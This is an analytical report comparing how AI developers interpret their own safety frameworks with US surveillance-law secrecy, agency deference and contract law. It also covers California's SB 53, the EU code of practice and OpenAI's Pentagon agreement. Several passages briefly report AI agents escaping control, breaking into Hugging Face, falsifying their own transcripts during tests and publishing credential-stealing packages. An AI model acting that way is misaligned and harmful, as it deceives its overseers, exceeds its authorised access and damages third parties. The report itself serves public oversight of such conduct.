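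SB 53 may not cover the disputed misalignment rule, which is in a separate OpenAI document, but a company's public statements about safety can have legal consequences under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state brought the case partly under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. Courts applying that law to misleading statements generally ask whether the public was likely to be deceived, so a company cannot rely only on what it privately meant.

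### Agencies that interpret their own regulations

Government agencies that interpret their own regulations are a better comparison on the question of authorship. Congress often lets an agency write detailed regulations, which the agency then has to interpret. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless it was plainly wrong.

The law professor John Manning criticized this rule in a 1996 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Congress writes the words of a statute, but when courts accept an agency's interpretation of its own regulation, the agency controls both the words and their meaning. Manning argued that this rewards vague drafting. For example, an agency might require factories to have "adequate ventilation", and few companies would object to such a mild phrase when the agency consults the public. Three years later, the agency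 could tell one factory that "adequate" means replacing the air twelve times an hour. The agency would have avoided a fight over the number and kept the freedom to choose it later, while the factory would have had no fair chance to prepare.

The Supreme Court nevertheless reaffirmed the rule in *Auer v. Robbins* in 1997, accepting an interpretation of overtime regulations that the Labor Department had set out in a brief for the same case. Lawyers have since called the practice Auer deference.

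In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the court kept Auer deference but restricted it. The dispute was over the word "relevant" in a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. The department had refused to backdate a Vietnam veteran's benefits because it did not consider his newly found service records "relevant". Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges must first use all the ordinary methods of interpretation and may defer only if the text is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position and draw on its expertise. It must reflect "fair and considered judgment", which rules out an excuse invented for a lawsuit or a new reading that unfairly surprises people. Four of the nine justices would have abandoned the doctrine.

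OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule would pass some of these tests. The text was ambiguous, the reading was reasonable, and the company adopted it officially. But OpenAI announced the reading in the document it used to justify leaving out the safeguards, and said it had only "recently realized" that the wording was unclear. A judge might doubt that this was a considered judgment rather than a late excuse. Google would have more trouble, because its spokesperson first defended the Deep Think release by pointing to tests of a different model.

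Courts owe companies no Auer deference and could reject their readings without considering Kisor. But a company's reading often prevails because no court examines it before the release. Companies can also write their frameworks without the public consultation that agencies usually need for a regulation. The incentive Manning identified, to write vague rules, is therefore at least as strong for companies. A developer gets credit for promising to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and can postpone deciding how much is sufficient until it has a product to sell.

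### Reading doubt against the drafter

Contract law takes nearly the opposite approach from Auer. If other methods of interpretation don't resolve an ambiguity, courts often choose the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote the words. Under California's civil code, courts are to interpret such language "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist".

One reason for the rule is that the drafter could easily have prevented the problem. Another is that a drafter may deliberately leave a term vague and decide later which meaning to assert. Manning has a similar worry about agencies, but here the drafter bears the consequences of the vagueness.

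The rule would favour the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's disputed row. Because both readings are possible and OpenAI wrote the text, the company should have installed the safeguards or shown that the model did not need them. The rule would also resolve doubts about "hardened" or "material" in favour of more testing and protection.

A court could not simply apply this rule to a safety framework, because a framework is not normally a contract and the public did not negotiate it. If California sought a fine, OpenAI could also argue that people need fair warning before the state punishes them, though that argument is less persuasive when the accused wrote the unclear rule. A more serious concern is that companies might respond by promising less. A developer that knew courts would read unclear wording against it could replace "sufficiently minimize" with "minimize where we consider it appropriate",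 which would leave little to enforce.

| | Who wrote the words | Who interprets them first | How doubt is usually resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret surveillance law | Congress | Government lawyers, then a closed court | In the government's favour, because nobody opposes it |
| An agency's own regulation | The agency | The agency | Sometimes in the agency's favour, within the limits set in *Kisor* |
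| A contract one party drafted | That party | Each party | Often against the drafter |
| A safety framework | The developer | The developer | In the developer's favour, unless a court or regulator intervenes |

The agency comparison fits best because it explains what is wrong even when a company publishes its reading. The developer writes the rule, waits until it knows how burdensome the rule will be, and then decides what it means. Secrecy makes this worse because nobody can object, and in those cases critics have good reason to cite the surveillance precedents. But Section 215 is a misleading comparison when it comes to authorship, because the NSA had no power to rewrite it. The drafter rule is less useful for describing what companies do, but it is a fair way to settle the doubts they create.

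### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

One AI company's limits depend directly on the government's reading of surveillance law. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had just fallen out with Anthropic, which insisted on barring mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

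The wording OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) was less absolute. The department could use the system for "all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other surveillance rules listed just before. The limit therefore depends on what those authorities allow, and the government has often interpreted them in secret.

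OpenAI published additional terms on 2 March, after criticism. Under these terms, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department also "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same wording. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the parties had not formally signed the revision as of the next day.

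The second sentence is a real improvement. The government buys data about Americans and considers this lawful, so a promise not to use such data for deliberate tracking goes beyond a promise to obey the law. But the surveillance lawyer Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the promise still leaves several words for the government to interpret. Officials usually describe Americans' data in large foreign intelligence collections as "incidental", which would make its collection neither intentional nor deliberate. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military would have obtained data on 980,000 Americans without targeting any of them.

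The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, so searching what it already holds does not count. Under that definition, an analyst might not be conducting "surveillance" by asking an OpenAI model to find everyone in a purchased database who had visited a particular mosque. The prohibitions on "tracking" and "monitoring" might still apply, but Laperruque notes that the laws named in the agreement do not generally define those terms. The executive branch has never published its explanation of how buying such data complies with the Fourth Amendment, so OpenAI's public promise depends partly on a legal reading that the public cannot see.

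OpenAI gives several reasons for confidence. It provides the system only through the cloud, controls the safeguards and can end the contract if the government violates it. The department also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These protections could matter more than the wording, because a model can refuse a request without anyone settling what "deliberate" means.

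OpenAI also says the agreement refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today", so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing those laws. This protects against an amendment but not clearly against a new interpretation. Between 2006 and 2013, the government used its interpretation of "relevant" to justify bulk collection without Congress changing the word.

Outsiders cannot check how the rest of the contract affects these terms, because OpenAI has not released it in full (TechRadar, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) describes a heavily redacted version that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit. In that version, the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates" for military requests. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract,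 then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase.

In July OpenAI repeated that its defence contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", according to principles quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company plans to enforce this partly through its own staff with security clearances. They may see how the military uses the models, but OpenAI has not said whether they may also read the legal opinions the government relies on to call a use lawful.

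## What must AI developers disclose under current law?

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. The law does not mention interpretations, so a developer can meet every disclosure duty without publishing how it reads an unclear clause in its framework. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring companies to disclose their interpretations, because those that sign it must justify their decisions to a regulator.

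### What SB 53 makes public

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models internally.

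The term "approaches" requires little of developers, so a company can publish a threshold that depends on the word "significantly" without ever defining it. Comparing the law with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that legislators had considered stricter terms.

| Subject | Proposed in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Describe methods "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject |
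| A release that would pose a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasoning behind the decision and how the company reached it | No equivalent duty |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send summaries to the state in confidence |
| Audits | Yearly outside audits of compliance with the company's own framework, from 2030 | None |
| A model that deceives its developer to get round controls | Report it, unless a test was designed to provoke it | Report it only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

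California may still demand more detail than the companies have offered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

On one point, SB 53 does require something like an interpretation in advance. A developer must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new public report. Google faced a similar question with Deep Think, when it had to decide whether a much higher score was a material change. But a developer can give this description in general terms, which somebody then has to interpret.

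A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. A developer that reads a safeguard requirement as not covering a model takes no steps under that requirement, so it arguably has none to report.

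SB 53 also allows a company to redact the documents it has to publish only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules don't apply to documents the company doesn't have to publish. Readers can therefore see that a paragraph is missing from a redacted framework, but they can't tell whether an internal memo defines one of the framework's words.

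### When a new reading is not a "modification"

If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. For example, if a framework requires extra safeguards once staff run a model on more than 1,000 machines, the company would have to announce raising that number to 5,000.

Now suppose the framework refers only to "large-scale" internal use, which the company has privately taken to mean more than 1,000 machines. If it raises that private number to 5,000, its staff gain the same freedom, but the published text doesn't change. The company could argue that it has modified nothing, since SB 53 requires it to publish the modified framework and there would be no new document to publish.

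California could reasonably reply that a written definition that staff must apply is part of the framework, which the act defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. Replacing the definition would then change the framework even if the web page stayed the same. The act also provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one of those purposes is transparency.

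This reply works best when a company replaces one written definition with another. If its safety group is deciding what a clause means for the first time, there is no earlier definition to modify. If the group judges each case separately without writing a definition, there may be nothing to publish. The notice duty therefore applies more readily to careful companies that record their readings than to careless ones that don't.

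### What the state can learn in private

Under California's SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to someone outside the company. A developer therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use. Instead, it must send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

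A summary might reveal how the company reads a phrase such as "large-scale internal deployment", but the law does not require that. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that the developer chooses which assessments to conduct, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

An employee could give the state more than the developer must disclose. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation and report it to the attorney general. An older law gives other California employees similar protection, according to Kodama and Chen. A safety researcher could therefore hand over a company memo that defines "large-scale" if she reasonably believed that the company was using the definition to break its own rule. These provisions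 would not clearly protect her if she gave the memo to a newspaper instead.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also demand documents during an investigation. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, two months before he sued the company. His complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is accurate, even a subpoena may not quickly produce a company's internal reasoning.

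### Misleading statements and penalties

SB 53's ban on misleading statements may be its strongest constraint on hidden readings. A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its framework. If a developer writes in its system card that "the model does not significantly help novices", but privately counts help as significant only if most novices succeed, the statement could still be true under that definition even if the model increased successes tenfold in a trial. Many readers would nevertheless feel misled.

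The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A memo written before the trial would help show good faith, but the company would still have to show that publishing the conclusion without the definition was reasonable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher considers this a weak deterrent for OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion when she wrote. For someone with $100,000 in savings, a proportional fine would be about 14 cents. A company that broke several rules, or one rule repeatedly, might pay more, but the law has no rule for counting violations.

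Only the California attorney general can ask a court to impose penalties under SB 53, so if he does not sue, the company's reading stands in a dispute over what the law means. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, but it could not seek the penalty itself. The attorney general had apparently not sought an SB 53 penalty from any developer by the end of November 2026. The title page of his complaint against OpenAI cites other state laws.

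### Europe's regulator gets the reasons

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

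Under the code, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI models, its safety framework and a report on each covered model it puts on the EU market. The report must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The company could hardly explain this convincingly without revealing something about how it interprets "sufficiently minimize". The AI Office would see the explanation, but the public might get only a summary.

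The code leaves developers some discretion. For example, signatories should have independent external evaluators assess each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code defines this phrase, but the company first decides whether its model qualifies, and the regulator can ask how it decided.

The code also includes guidance on interpretation. According to the passage quoted in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the rapid pace of AI development makes "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation" particularly important. This means choosing the meaning that best serves a rule's aim. For example, a company that must protect against a model escaping its control should be slow to conclude that testing does not count as "deployment", since a model can escape during a test.

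Interpreting a rule by its purpose does not always favour caution. In the Section 215 case, it expanded the US government's surveillance power. The government argued that bulk collection was "relevant" partly because investigators could not achieve their aim without it. The EU code's stated purpose is to assess and reduce risk, so the same method should usually expand a company's duties.

The clause covers how to read the code, so a company could argue that it does not apply to the company's own framework. That argument is rather weak if the company wrote the framework to meet the code, because a narrow reading of the framework could leave the code's commitments unmet. But the code does not bind courts, and a regulator would still have to discover the narrow reading before objecting to it.

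### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Kodama and Chen identify two main differences. RAISE requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days, and it requires more detailed frameworks. The added detail could bring some definitions into the published text, but a developer could still adopt a new reading of any words that remain vague.

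Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds audits. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework must decide what the framework means, so audits could expose disputed readings. But if the auditor accepts the company's private definition, the audit will only check whether the company followed a rule the public has never seen.

### Why companies keep two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It kept its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI did something similar in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

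OpenAI explained that its older *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the new document covers specific legal duties. Anthropic gave a similar reason, saying its voluntary policy would describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

There is a practical case for this arrangement. SB 53 concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the companies' older policies used other measures. A company may also promise more in a voluntary policy if it does not risk a fine for every promise it breaks.

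Gallagher, less generously, describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She thinks Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and that other companies will do the same. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

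Her criticism of the effect is stronger than her account of the motive. Whatever Anthropic intended, the clauses most worth arguing over are now in a document the company calls voluntary. If the legal document requires no particular safeguard at a given tier, Anthropic doesn't need to stretch its meaning to justify omitting one.

SB 53 may still cover the voluntary documents to some extent. It defines a framework by what it does, and the *Preparedness Framework* also contains documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. California could argue that this document is part of OpenAI's legal framework, whatever the company calls it. OpenAI would answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has designated one. The ban on misleading statements is a safer basis for enforcement because it covers what a developer says about its "management of catastrophic risk" in any document.

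### Why California's rules missed the Hugging Face attack

California's disclosure rules did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to a Politico report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI announced the break-in voluntarily.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Stolen model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by high totals for casualties and damage.

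The fourth category, which is harder to rule out, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. LawAI reports that some of the agents falsified their own transcripts while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. But the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI argues a developer cannot judge with confidence. Under the July 2025 draft, which lacked this condition, the falsified transcripts would probably have been reportable.

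OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office, although it was unclear whether it had to. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has published guidelines that extend "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines interpret an awkward text broadly, but companies can read and challenge them, which nobody could do with the US government's secret reading of "relevant".

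Companies may still read the duty more narrowly than the Commission does. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A narrow reading of a reporting duty is particularly hard to detect because the regulator may not learn about either the incident or the reading.

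### Proposals to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

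This would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's definition seems to exclude an agent that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI without threatening anyone else's data. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request but found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given the company's behavior while legislators were debating it. OpenAI did not propose that developers disclose how they interpret their frameworks.

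LawAI's proposals would go further. They would replace judgments about "materially increased" risk with events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting round its developer's controls. Developers would also report to the state each quarter any determination that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a dangerous capability. These reports would reveal developers' conclusions about their models, but not necessarily the definitions behind them. The Office of Emergency Services could also compel records and testimony after an incident, which could reveal those definitions.

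In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and he published their recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving companies to write their own, and independent organisations would test models throughout development. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

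The new standards would change who interprets the rules as well as who writes them. The testing organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could no longer rely on being the first to decide what a threshold means. It would still have to interpret the standards to apply them in its daily work, but like the NSA, it would be interpreting rules that somebody else had written.

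Newsom signed two laws in September under which California will certify verification organisations and register AI auditors. The state must publish the criteria for certifying the organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). The November recommendations need new legislation. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026)).

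## Has forced disclosure of surveillance rulings worked?

In 2015, two years after a leak exposed the secret reading of "relevant", Congress required the US government to publish the surveillance court's important legal rulings. The government has since released several, including some that embarrassed it. But in 2026 it withheld a ruling on searches of Americans' messages while asking Congress to renew the law at issue. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has never had a comparable duty to publish.

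### What Congress required

Before the leak, the public could read only three opinions by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) or its review court, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results*. The government argued that even a redacted opinion might help a sophisticated adversary work out how US agencies gather intelligence. In December 2012 the Senate rejected Senator Jeff Merkley's proposal to push the government towards publishing opinions.

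Section 402 of the USA FREEDOM Act covers every ruling by the FISC or its review court that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, must review each ruling in consultation with the attorney general and publish as much of it as practicable. The director may redact passages, or withhold a whole ruling if necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. If the director withholds a whole ruling, he or she must publish an unclassified summary, prepared by the attorney general, of how the court interpreted the law.

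According to FAS's *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*, an intelligence official had already objected that a Justice Department summary would convey the administration's understanding of a ruling, not the court's statement. Section 402 requires a notice that the summary is not part of the court's opinion, but readers would still have to rely on the summary. The problem is worst when the government loses, because it then writes the only public account of a ruling against itself.

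Congress set no time limit for these reviews in 2015. In 2024 it required the director to finish each review "as soon as practicable" and within 180 days of starting it. It did not say when a review had to start, so the director could delay the deadline by starting late. The administration's public documentation sets a stricter deadline, "within 180 days of issuance", according to the WIRED report excerpted in *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, but an administration can change its own documentation without asking Congress.

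### What the published rulings revealed

In April 2021 the government released a ruling on Section 702 that the FISC's presiding judge, James Boasberg, had issued 159 days earlier. Lawfare's *Summary* shows that readers could follow his review of the rules for choosing targets and searching the data, his Fourth Amendment analysis and his account of compliance problems. The government withheld how many certifications (the yearly documents that set the scope of collection) it had submitted. It therefore managed to publish a court's legal reasoning while hiding operational detail, although outsiders cannot tell whether an adversary learned anything from the release.

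A ruling from April 2022 was more embarrassing. The blogger Locke Step writes in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the government unsealed it a year later and that the court had counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The FBI had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

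When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it required FBI agents to record their reasons for searching for an American's communications and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that most of these procedures already existed inside the FBI. It also reports that a March 2025 FISC opinion revealed systematic violations of the new requirements. Congress and the public could therefore see that writing the rules into law had not been enough to ensure compliance.

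The FBI's recorded searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The published rulings probably contributed to the fall by giving Congress specific abuses to respond to, but they were not the only cause, since the FBI had tightened its procedures before Congress acted.

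Older rulings were much harder to obtain. The Intercept (2016) reported the Brennan Center's finding that 25 to 30 significant rulings and orders from 2003 to 2013 were still classified. Yahoo was asking the government to release and explain one court order the company had received. The government maintained that section 402 did not apply to rulings made before the act passed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for some of these older rulings and lost in 2019. EFF said the result had "blunted a key provision" of the reform.

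The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read the surveillance court's legal opinions. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*. Outsiders have therefore depended mostly on the government's willingness to carry out section 402.

### Why the OLC can keep its opinions secret

In their 2004 best practices for OLC, former OLC lawyers also urged the office to publish its opinions promptly unless it had strong reasons not to, but each administration could decide how far to follow that advice. The DOJ OLC Transparency Act, a 2022 Senate bill, would have required publication, but Congress did not pass it.

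The Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to request government records, but agencies may withhold much of the advice they receive while making decisions. EFF used the act to seek an OLC memo on the FBI's surveillance powers. Privacy SOS's *Federal court rules in favor of secret law* describes how a federal court in Washington let the Justice Department keep the memo secret. An appeals court agreed in January 2014.

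The appeal judges reasoned that the OLC had only advised the FBI, which remained free to set its own policy. The memo was therefore not part of the FBI's "working law", the rules an agency actually applies and cannot withhold as advice. This reasoning makes sense if the FBI was free to ignore the memo, but the OLC itself calls its advice "controlling". The ambiguity benefits the government, because officials can rely on an opinion as authoritative while the department withholds it as advice.

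The government defends this secrecy mainly by arguing that publicity would make legal advice less candid. An official who is unsure whether a plan is lawful should ask early, while the plan is still easy to abandon. If she expects the answer to become public, she may ask by telephone, wait until the plan is nearly final, or not ask at all. The lawyer may also soften a warning that the president's opponents could quote. The public would then have a document to read, but legal review would be a weaker check on unlawful plans.

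This is a strong argument for protecting drafts and advice on plans that officials abandoned. It is a weaker argument for protecting a final opinion that an agency is already acting on, because that opinion has the effect of a rule. Secrecy did not make John Yoo's surveillance memoranda more careful, and it kept colleagues who could have corrected them from seeing them.

Since 2015, the FISC's judges have known that the government must consider their significant rulings for publication, and they have still written detailed criticisms of the FBI. This suggests that publication need not stop people who give legal answers from being candid, although the judges have life tenure. The court's record is weaker evidence about whether publication deters people from asking legal questions. The agencies need the court's approval to run the Section 702 programme, whereas an official who dislikes publicity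 can often avoid asking the OLC.

### The 2026 ruling on search filters

On 17 March 2026, the FISC approved another year of collection under Section 702 but objected to filters analysts used to sort their search results. The ruling is still secret. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays the *New York Times*' report that the court treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that person.

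Suppose an analyst searches for a foreign target's email address and gets 500 messages. She then picks an American's name from a menu to see only the 12 messages that involve him. The court reportedly considers this a second search, for the American, rather than a way of sorting the first search's results. On that view, an FBI agent who did the same would need approval, a written reason and a record of the search.

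The dispute is therefore about how to interpret what counts as a search. The agencies read a duty narrowly, as AI developers usually do with their safety commitments.

Defenders of the programme describe the problem as a technical question that the government has largely resolved. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises a staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. According to the post, officials did not at first regard the use of an FBI filter as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided that it should count as one, so the FBI now records and restricts the filter's use. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a mild description of the court's concern, that the agencies' proposed approach "could present deficiencies".

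This account leaves two reports unexplained. Official talking points relayed by The American Prospect (2026) say that the court required the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools". The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department was appealing the ruling. The department may have accepted the court's view of the FBI's menu while disputing its view of tools at the NSA or CIA, but only the ruling and the appeal papers could confirm that.

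In an article that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted as *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Jake Laperruque argues that the agencies were reading Americans' private messages without following the rules for searches. Auditors could not review those searches, and the annual statistics omitted them.

If he is right, the FBI cannot answer the criticism with its compliance figures. A government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling reported that the FBI was 98.9% compliant on searches for Americans. At that rate, the 7,413 searches recorded in 2025 would include about 82 violations. If analysts had also made 1,000 unrecorded searches through filters, there would be about 1,082 violations and the compliance rate would be about 87%. The 1,000 is a hypothetical figure, and the public has no way to find out the real one.

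Ordinary courts have considered related questions in public. Locke Step recounts that the Second Circuit held in 2019 that searching the collected data raises a Fourth Amendment question separate from the original collection. A federal judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for a US resident's messages without a warrant, although she allowed the evidence. Lawyers on both sides can quote those decisions and argue about them, which they cannot do with the FISC's ruling on filters.

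### Three missed dates

Senator Ron Wyden began pressing for the ruling's release in April, when Section 702 was close to expiring. On 30 April he offered to support a short extension if the ruling was published, according to Demand Progress' *Wyden to Force Declassification of Secret Court Opinion on FISA "Serious Abuses"* (2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected. The Intercept (2026) reports that he warned of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material".

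Cotton may have been right that Wyden's account was misleading, but he could not show the public how, because the ruling was classified. The same day, Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed to ask the administration to release the ruling. Wyden's office overstated this agreement as a commitment to ensure its declassification.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what set it | Result |
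|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Request by Cotton and Warner | No release |
| 13 September | 180 days from the ruling | No release and no summary |
| 6 November | Demand by Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff for the ruling, an explanation and the names of those responsible | No release by 4 December, and apparently no public reply |

The administration has not publicly explained the delay. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in writing in July that he expected release "in advance of the statutory deadline". When WIRED asked about the missed date in October, the White House, the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office did not respond.

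The government could argue, with support in the text, that it has not missed the legal deadline because the 180 days run from the start of the review, not the ruling. But if the review began on 1 June, for example, the 180 days ended on 28 November. Only a later start would excuse the silence in December, and officials would then have to explain why they had waited when committee leaders had asked for release by mid-May. The pending appeal does not obviously excuse the delay either, because section 402 has no exception for rulings under appeal.

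Changes of leadership may have contributed. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as intelligence director in May, and an acting director served until the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on 28 July, 47 days before the September date. Baratta (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the duty to review and publish lay with Clayton's office. If Clayton believed the ruling was too sensitive to publish even in redacted form, the law allowed him to issue the attorney general's summary instead.

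Members of Congress could learn more than the public. Representative Thomas Massie said in April that he had read the ruling, and he cited it as a reason to vote against renewal. This was an improvement on 2011, when many representatives never had access to the briefing paper on phone records. But voters could not judge whether Massie or his opponents had drawn the right conclusion from the ruling. IBTimes UK, citing WIRED, reports that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued on Section 702 in March mentioned the court's findings.

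### Wyden's other secret interpretation

Wyden also says the government is relying on a different secret interpretation of Section 702, one that "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans". He described it in a classified letter to other members of Congress. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* cites sources who said he was referring to another classified opinion, although some journalists had assumed he meant the ruling on filters. Massie likewise described the ruling and Wyden's letter as two separate documents.

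The interpretation is at least three years old. Wyden said in a press release that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had addressed it in a classified annex to its 2023 report but left it out of its 2026 report. By then, President Trump had removed the Board's three Democratic members, and its only remaining member was a former Trump appointee.

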